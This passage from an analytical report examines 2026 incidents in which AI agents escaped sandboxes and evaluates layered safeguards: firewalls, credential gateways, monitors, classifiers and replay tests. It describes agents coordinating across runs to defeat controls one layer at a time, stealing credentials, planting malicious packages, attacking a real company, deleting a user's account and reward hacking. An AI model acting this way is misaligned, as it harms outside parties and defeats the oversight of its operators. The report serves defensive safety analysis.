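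Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who built a system for classifying the human causes of aviation accidents, objected in 2000 that Reason's model is too vague to use because it never defines the holes. After an accident, an investigator can identify a hole wherever a better control would have helped. It is easy to make the same mistake with the ten cases, because almost any missing safeguard looks decisive once the outcome is known.

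In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed, and that failures in layers of defence often share causes such as cost-cutting. One of her examples is the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India, where several safety devices were out of action at once. An analyst who multiplied their separate failure rates would have thought this almost impossible.

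Both points apply at OpenAI. The package server accepted a valid credential and stored a file, as it was built to do, and this gave agents in separate runs a way to communicate. The weakness was the combination of a shared credential, a server that stored files, and tasks that agents could not finish, with no obvious hole in any single layer of defence.

### Agents that search for holes and remember them

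In Reason's model, a hazard gets through if the holes in the defenses happen to line up, but an agent stuck on a task can search for the holes. When it finds one, it may leave a record that lets later agents start from there.

If three layers are independent and a run has a 1% chance of finding the hole in any given layer, a run that starts with no help has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three. Across 1,200 such runs, about as many as used OpenAI's July message board, the chance that at least one gets through is roughly 0.12%.

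If the runs share what they find, the first 400 can look for a hole in the outermost layer, the next 400 in the second and the last 400 in the third. Each group has about a 98% chance of finding one, so the chance of getting through all three is about 95%, even though the layers are as strong as before and have no common cause of failure.

Agents that share a record of their findings can get past security controls one at a time, over several days. OpenAI recommends independent controls partly because agents "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls", which is true only if each hole closes before another agent can use it. Independence still protects against a single fault that opens everything, but it does much less against agents that build on earlier findings.

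The events in July look more like the second calculation than the first. According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, there were more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do.

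Discoveries also spread between tests. After one agent made a Hugging Face worker return its own files, agents in separate evaluations did the same. An agent running a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took a production credential from the message board and used it to read protected data. The model behind most of the attack had been in training while the earlier message board existed, and its agents set up the new one.

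If a hole stays open long enough, a later agent can use it even if nobody tells it where the hole is. For example, two of Anthropic's models used the same route to the internet months apart.

### Raftari's measures of assurance

Raftari proposes two ways to turn the state of a system's controls into one number. Each of six areas (task scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response) gets a score between 0 and 1. Overall assurance is either the lowest score or the product of all six. He suggests using the product when the controls fail more or less independently.

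| Scores | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All six at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Five at 0.9 and one at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| All six at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.00006 |

The minimum is useful because strong scores elsewhere cannot offset the weakest area, but it gives the same result whether one area is weak or all six are. The product distinguishes those two cases, though it falls whenever someone adds another imperfect control to the list. Although Raftari introduces the minimum as a conservative choice, the product is more cautious because it is never higher than the minimum.

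Neither measures the chance that an agent escapes when controls back one another up. If the scores are probabilities, their product is the chance that every control works, but containment may need only one to work. The three controls in the earlier calculation show the difference.

| | Independent controls | With the 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 90% | 90% |
| All three work | 73% | 81% |
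| At least one works | 99.9% | 95% |

The shared cause makes it more likely that everything is in order, but also much more likely that nothing is. The minimum does not change. An organisation that relied on either of Raftari's measures could miss common-cause failures, even though he warns that correlated failures must be measured.

A sensible assessment would multiply the probabilities of success for steps that must all succeed, such as detection, decision and stopping, because an alert is useless if nobody can end the run. For controls that back each other up, it would use a calculation like c + (1 − c)q³.

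A bigger problem is that Raftari gives no procedure for assigning the scores. Before July, Anthropic would presumably have given its network isolation a high score because it believed the connection was closed, and it could have found the right score only by testing the connection.

Raftari also defines risk as the chance that an agent crosses a boundary, multiplied by the expected impact and by the expected time until containment. A more detailed version raises the risk for pressure to complete the task, broad capabilities, exposure to outside systems and shared state, and lowers it for monitoring and readiness to respond. Two extra terms give broad capabilities more weight when an agent is under pressure or can share discoveries, which is consistent with what happened at OpenAI.

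The formula is untested. Raftari has not estimated any of its weights from data and calls it a research specification, not a calibrated predictor. Some of its structure also looks doubtful. It multiplies by time, which makes sense for an intruder who steals more every hour, but the PocketOS agent did nearly all its damage in nine seconds. It also has no term for a dependency shared by monitoring and response, such as the store where OpenAI kept both the credentials for its monitoring tool and the keys to the server that the tool monitored.

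### Few cases, mostly told by the organisations involved

Ten cases can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures and finds that neither establishes a shared technical root cause or a rate of recurrence. It marks their factual claims as preliminary unless independently corroborated. Of its 99 sources, five concern the incidents themselves, and none of those five was peer reviewed.

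Most of the dates and causes in the opening table come from the organisations that ran the agents, suffered the breach or sold the product. They know the most about what happened, but they also have reputations and possibly legal claims to protect. OpenAI's timeline is unusually detailed, but OpenAI chose what to include in it.

Outside investigators have limits too. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. It did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which it had not seen before publication. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage AI developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its judgments about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this influence is a reason to trust them more.

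Some of the times in the table may prove too short as companies find earlier incidents. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April. In August, Anthropic found the one from January, which roughly doubled its longest known delay in discovery.

The largest gap is in reports of near misses. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for collecting these reports along with those of accidents, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), and investigators can use them to look for patterns across many events. AI developers have published very few reports of near misses. OpenAI's account of the substituted container image that no workload ran is a rare example, and it was published only because a much larger incident had prompted a full investigation.

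METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies in an early 2026 METR assessment anonymously shared only two more. The full collection had grown to 44 incidents by the time The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic's large share of the public cases probably reflects how much it publishes, and is weak evidence that its models are the most dangerous.

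Successful controls are even harder to study. If an egress rule blocks an agent and the agent gives up, the only record may be a line in a log. The cases therefore over-represent combinations of controls that failed, and we cannot tell from them how often the same combinations worked.

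## Which combinations of safeguards have evidence behind them

The incidents provide more evidence about safeguards that failed than about ones that work. But some controls held during real attacks, and since August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have tested their safeguards on recordings and simulations of the summer's incidents. Most of this evidence covers one safeguard at a time, so the case for combining them depends partly on inferring what each would still do if another failed.

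### One request through a combined design

Suppose the shop's developer again asks an agent to install the date-handling package and correct the forty delivery dates. This time, the shop has combined most of the measures that OpenAI, Anthropic and others now recommend.

The shop's system starts a virtual machine for this task alone. A firewall lets the virtual machine contact only a package proxy and a gateway to the database. The firewall runs outside the virtual machine, under an account the agent cannot use, so an agent that took full control of the virtual machine still could not change the firewall.

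The agent requests the package from the proxy. The proxy has its own firewall, which allows only downloads from approved registries. Agents can fetch packages from the proxy but cannot store files on it, so they cannot use it to leave messages for one another.

To correct the dates, the agent sends its changes to the gateway, which adds a credential that the agent never sees. The shop created this credential for the task. It expires within an hour, works only from the gateway's network address and can change only the delivery-date column. The gateway also refuses changes to any order that isn't on the developer's list of forty.

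Before the update goes ahead, the gateway shows the developer the old and new dates and waits for approval. It saves the old dates so the shop can restore them. Installing an approved package or looking up an order doesn't trigger a prompt, which keeps prompts few enough for the developer to read each one.

The firewalls, the proxy and the gateway all send records to a separate log server, where they can add entries but not change or delete them. Each entry includes the task number, so an investigator can tell which agent acted. The shop has agreed in advance that the on-call engineer may end the task and cancel its credential without asking the developer. The tools for this do not run on the proxy or the gateway.

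### The same request with a compromised package proxy

If an intruder takes over the package proxy, they can send the agent a malicious package and gain control of its virtual machine. The proxy's records can no longer be trusted. At OpenAI, control of the package server also gave agents a route to the internet and a place to share discoveries. In this design, most of the other controls still work.

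| What the intruder tries | What remains in the way |
|---|---|
| Contact an outside server | Both firewalls, which the proxy does not control |
| Steal the database credential | The gateway holds it, and it works only from the gateway's address |
| Change other orders | The gateway refuses orders that are not on the list |
| Enter wrong dates for the forty orders | The developer may notice, and the shop can restore the old dates |
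| Hide the activity | The firewalls and the gateway keep sending their own records |
| Plant harmful code in the ordering software | Only the shop's checks before release |

The last row is the most serious gap because the package becomes part of the ordering software, which will later run outside all the limits around the agent and with its own access to customers' data. The shop could compare the package's digital fingerprint with one obtained directly from the publisher. That would catch a substitution by the proxy, but not a package that was malicious from the start.

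The design also puts all four protections in the gateway. It holds the credential, enforces the list, requests approval and stores the old dates, so an intruder who controlled it could defeat them all. Keeping the gateway simple and storing the old dates on another system would be better.

### Evidence from real incidents

The published evidence covers parts of this design but not the whole of it. Several parts have held in real incidents.

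| Part of the design | When it worked | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits outside the sandbox | OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent that had full control of its virtual machine | The agent then got out through the package server |
| Credentials tied to an address | Okta's restriction stopped attackers with a stolen Drift token | One company, which sells access controls |
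| Narrow credentials | Hugging Face's cluster refused an agent's request for stored secrets | Another credential there opened several clusters |
| A person's check before an action | An open-source maintainer refused malicious code from an agent in AISI's test | The maintainer was reviewing one proposal, not a long series of prompts |
| Separate logs | Cloudflare reconstructed a theft after the attackers deleted the export job | The logs helped only after the theft |
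| Stop authority | AISI ended all its runs within an hour of an alert | The activity had begun up to three days earlier |

The first row is the best argument for combining safeguards, because a second firewall around the package server would have closed the agent's other route. The Hugging Face example is almost a natural experiment, since the same attackers encountered a narrow credential and a broad one in the same week, with very different results.

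Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach has less direct evidence behind it. The deletion at PocketOS shows the danger of leaving a powerful token in a file, but no published case shows an agent looking for a credential and failing to get it because it was kept elsewhere.

### OpenAI's new research environment

OpenAI is rebuilding its research environment along similar lines. High-risk model code must run in virtual machines, with network limits at the sandbox and independent limits at the cluster around it. Further controls should prevent a compromised workload from changing its own network boundary, as agents did in July when they created public load balancers. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing any supporting service that these workloads can still reach.

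To improve detection, OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and sensors on host machines. Automated tests will regularly check whether the controls work, and the company's own models will search the environment for weaknesses.

OpenAI lists all of this under "changes made", but much of the work was unfinished when it published the report in August. For example, staff were still developing a system that would end a run if nobody answered an alert.

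### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Responders had no such rule on 27 June.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so the time from detection to a pause could reach an hour. On 19 July, a pause an hour after detection would still have come 1 hour and 40 minutes before agents read the secrets. The rule would not stop harm that happens within seconds, as it did at PocketOS, where it took nine seconds, so the shop's design also includes a check before the action.

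Staff could still wrongly dismiss an alert as a false alarm, for example because it came from a hacking test, where they expect attacks. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between runs and attempts to get round a boundary. A specific enough list should settle such cases in advance. OpenAI also plans to specify who may isolate systems and approve their return to service.

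### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic had relied on a single layer of defence. To add others, it moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and now asks outside partners to keep its models' API keys outside the test environment. Before a series of tests, partners should check the sandbox itself rather than a description of it, by having the model examine the configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.

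In the security drive that began in April, Anthropic had already set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It had also retired some shared internal services, any of which could have caused several failures at once.

Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations for signs of escape. In tests run in its own sandboxes, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. It found configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise beyond the sandbox. This is modest evidence that the outer boundary held even when something inside it was misconfigured.

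### OpenAI's tests of its production safeguards

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI used it to compare the short, generic instructions it gives research models with the harness and standing instructions from its commercial products. With the commercial setup, the rate of attacks could fall to less than 1% of the original.

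OpenAI calls this result preliminary and gives only the ratio. If the original rate was 50%, a hundredfold drop would leave about five attacks in every thousand runs, so a secure sandbox would still be necessary. The report also attributes the setup to ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another.

In a second test, OpenAI applied the model that reviews risky tool calls to recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The company does not say how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer flags harmless actions. Recorded runs also cannot show what an agent would have tried next if the reviewer had blocked an action.

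OpenAI's third result, obtained with hindsight, is that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That would have been ample time for a 30-minute decision, but the alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

### Anthropic's replays of three incidents

Anthropic published more detailed results in September. It ran several safeguards over the transcripts of its first three incidents and counted the actions each safeguard would have flagged or denied. In a separate experiment, it had newer models resume each transcript just before the original model did something harmful, and recorded whether they went ahead with the next step.

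| Safeguard or model | Mythos 5's malicious package | Research model's break-in | Opus 4.7's attack on a real company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of actions flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 7% denied | 55% denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% flagged | Incident flagged | About 50% flagged |
| Opus 5, restarted | Always held back | Almost never held back | Held back about half the time |
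| Mythos 5.1, restarted | Held back about 85% of the time | About 75% | About 82% |

The cyber classifiers look the most consistent, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But they also flagged the opening instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), because those instructions described a hacking exercise. They would therefore have stopped the test before anything went wrong, so laboratories switch them off when they measure hacking ability.

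Auto mode, a Claude Code feature, checks each proposed action and denies dangerous ones, but the agent can then try something else. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was denied again. Anthropic thinks auto mode may have allowed most of the research model's actions because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, and Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block those.

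What happens after a denial matters as much as how often denials occur. If each action had an independent 7% chance of denial, the chance of at least one denial in 50 actions would be about 97%, so a system that ended the run at the first denial would probably have stopped the research model. Auto mode asks the user what to do after three denials in a row. At 7%, the chance that any given three actions are all denied is about 0.03%. These figures are rough because real denials tend to cluster, but a warning to the user would have been much less likely in this case than in the other two.

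Results from the offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the work is done, are the only published evidence of how two of these safeguards might complement each other. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, where auto mode did best, but it flagged the research model's incident, where auto mode did worst. Together, the monitor and auto mode would have caught all three incidents. But an offline monitor can only limit later harm, and three incidents are too few to estimate how often both safeguards would fail at once. A monitor that relies on a model's own account of its work can also miss harm that the model has misjudged.

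Anthropic says its newest safeguard, a monitor built in August to stop sandbox escapes as they happen, reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. Anthropic gives no detection rate, and it built the monitor after finding the first three of them.

### Simulated versions of the incidents

Restarting a model in the middle of another model's work is an artificial test, so Anthropic also built simulations in which each model starts from the beginning. In one, the model gets a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. An AI model acting as an automated auditor simulates the internet and the people on it.

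Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took at least one of several actions, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Across 150 runs, the rate of severely harmful runs was 82% for Mythos 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the two newer models, whose rates are too close to rank them.

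These percentages do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad conduct and Anthropic does not know how often such impossible tasks arise elsewhere. In every harmful run, the model had correctly identified that at least part of the situation was fake.

In the simulation, the older Opus 4.7 was harmful in 22% of runs, fewer than either newer model, but it was the model that attacked a real company in four separate runs and deleted a user's account. A fairly low score in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave safely on a live network.

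Anthropic also simulated the attack on Hugging Face, using simple software flaws so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of its eight production models carried out the attack. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This suggests that the simulation can detect a dangerous tendency and that faulty training tasks can create one.

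### From a known incident to a new one

A model's success on one incident is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Opus 5 held back every time in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never in the research model's.

Designers who test a safeguard on a recording of a past incident know what happened, so they can adjust the safeguard until it catches that case. An agent may respond to the new safeguard in ways the recording doesn't show. The next incident may also be of a different kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), for example, describes models that submitted forms or got past paywalls on sites they were allowed to visit. Even a perfect monitor for sandbox escapes would have missed these actions.

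Krentsel and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary software. An agent working to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data made it six times as fast. The new version passed every correctness test but no longer stored anything. The test data followed a predictable pattern that real users' data would not have, so the program could generate each expected answer. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of tests can guarantee good behaviour in a changing world, and that developers must keep revising their tests with evidence from actual use.

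Anthropic's experience supports this. Before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. It has since added such a test, but says other gaps probably remain.

In a fairer test, designers would adjust a safeguard using some incidents, then try it once on incidents they had held back. Anthropic could do something close to this with its January incident, which it left out of its classifier tests and its restarts of newer models. The test would still be imperfect, because that incident came from the same outside company's exercises as the other three.

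### The Agent Authenticator

The replay tests concern models and monitors. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator deals with credentials, and would use something closer to a passkey instead of passwords and tokens that an agent can copy.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a login password, so there is no password to steal. The private key typically stays in secure hardware and signs a fresh challenge from the website at each login. Agents cannot use ordinary passkeys because a person must physically confirm each login.

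In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator creates a private key in secure hardware for one agent and one service. A person then uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists what the agent may do, when its authority ends and which actions need fresh approval.

When the agent requests an action, the harness supplies the service's address from the live connection, so text that misleads the model cannot redirect the credential to an attacker's site. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs it. For a high-risk action, it first sends a summary to the person's phone, and the approval covers only that action. The service makes its own checks, then issues a short-lived token that is useless without the agent's key.

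The authenticator also records every action it signs or refuses. Each record is linked to the one before, so deleting one leaves a detectable gap. If an agent hands part of its work to another, the second agent's mandate cannot be broader than the first's.

At PocketOS, a mandate limited to web domains would have blocked the deletion of a storage volume, but only if the hosting company, Railway, or a program between Railway and the agent could distinguish changing a domain from deleting a volume. Railway's ordinary tokens apparently did not allow that distinction.

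Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents from which he drew his four classes of failure, and contained the other two. He has not yet built a full version, so he reasoned about these outcomes rather than measuring them. He also used the same incidents to define the problem and to assess the solution, which made a favourable result likely. The evaluation shows that the design addresses the failures he identified, but not that it would work in practice.

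The design also assumes that no attacker has administrator control of a developer's machine. OpenAI's agents gained that level of control on several of its machines in July. An attacker with that control still could not copy a key out of secure hardware, but could defeat the software check that identifies which program is asking for a signature. High-risk actions would still need a person's approval.

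Keys, mandates and records all depend on the authenticator, much as the shop's protections depend on its gateway. Ganesan reduces this dependence by having each service itself verify signatures and mandates and keep evidence of the latest record. Outsiders could detect it if the authenticator stopped or altered its records. His analysis is informal, and he plans to check the main properties mathematically.

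### Blocked work and false alarms

The new controls have delayed work at both laboratories. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. It also stopped developing most new product features during its spring security drive. OpenAI ended all training and use of the model behind most of the July attack.

False alarms become a serious problem on long tasks. Suppose a monitor wrongly denies one harmless action in a thousand and ends the run at the first denial. About 63% of harmless runs with 1,000 actions would then end early (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Ending a run at the first denial is good protection for a hacking test, where losing a run is much less serious than a break-in. For the shop, it would make more sense to block only that action and ask the developer.

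Anthropic does not use its cyber classifiers or auto mode in hacking tests because they flag too much. Those tests therefore have to rely more on isolation and on monitors that check specifically for actions outside the permitted targets.

### The load on reviewers

Someone also has to judge what the monitors flag. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would have taken one person more than 75 years of full-time work. The Next Web doubts that many other developers could run an investigation on this scale.

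Human review can fail even when a monitor correctly flags a problem. In the spring, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers dismissed some real faults as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its rules on when staff may dismiss a flag.

Approval prompts have the same problem on a smaller scale. Ganesan's design limits them to actions listed in the mandate and shows people exactly what they are signing, but he acknowledges that only studies of real users could show whether people read the prompts carefully. Automatic limits, such as the shop's list of forty orders, need less human attention. They work best where someone can state in advance exactly what the agent should be able to change.

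### Work that needs the internet

Some useful work requires a network connection, and banning connections altogether would push people to find exceptions. As a compromise, OpenAI uses a service that supplies stored copies of web content. It allows live fetching for some research on a case-by-case basis, but not for high-risk work. Stored copies are enough for reading documentation, but they can't be used to test how an agent deals with a site that changes or responds.

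When an outside partner's test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop actions outside the permitted scope. This condition is sensible, but it relies on the kind of monitor whose performance on new incidents is least certain. An allowlist and a ban on sending data would still help if the monitor missed something.

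The choice is easier for the shop, because the approved packages and the one database it needs are available without open internet access. Many business tasks are probably more like the shop's than like a hacking test, so they could run under strict network limits with fairly little disruption.

### Reviewers inside the laboratories

Outside reviewers can question beliefs that everyone in a company shares. Anthropic found the January incident, which its own review had missed, just by collecting transcripts for METR.

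Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data.

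OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

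Critics say this falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which there are no standards yet.

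Access to staff matters because some of the most important failures in July concerned what people knew and whom they told. A reviewer who reads only code and model outputs could miss a warning that never reached the right manager. Apollo can speak with approved employees, but under its terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can publish information from those conversations only with a formal statement from OpenAI or independent confirmation. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo may say so.

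Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company with so much control over the scope of a review cannot call it independent. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits listed in the article appear in the companies' own announcements. Reviewers with limited access can still find problems. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during an earlier pilot. According to the article, OpenAI says it has fixed these in its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

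Even reviewers with generous access have too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that something will always go unreviewed. Delegating the reading to AI agents is also risky, because they were often unreliable in the outside review of the July incident.

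A small team might therefore achieve more by testing safeguards than by reading everything. It could devise incidents the laboratory's designers have not seen, run them without warning, and time how long staff take to notice and stop them. These tests would provide some of the evidence that replays of known incidents cannot.
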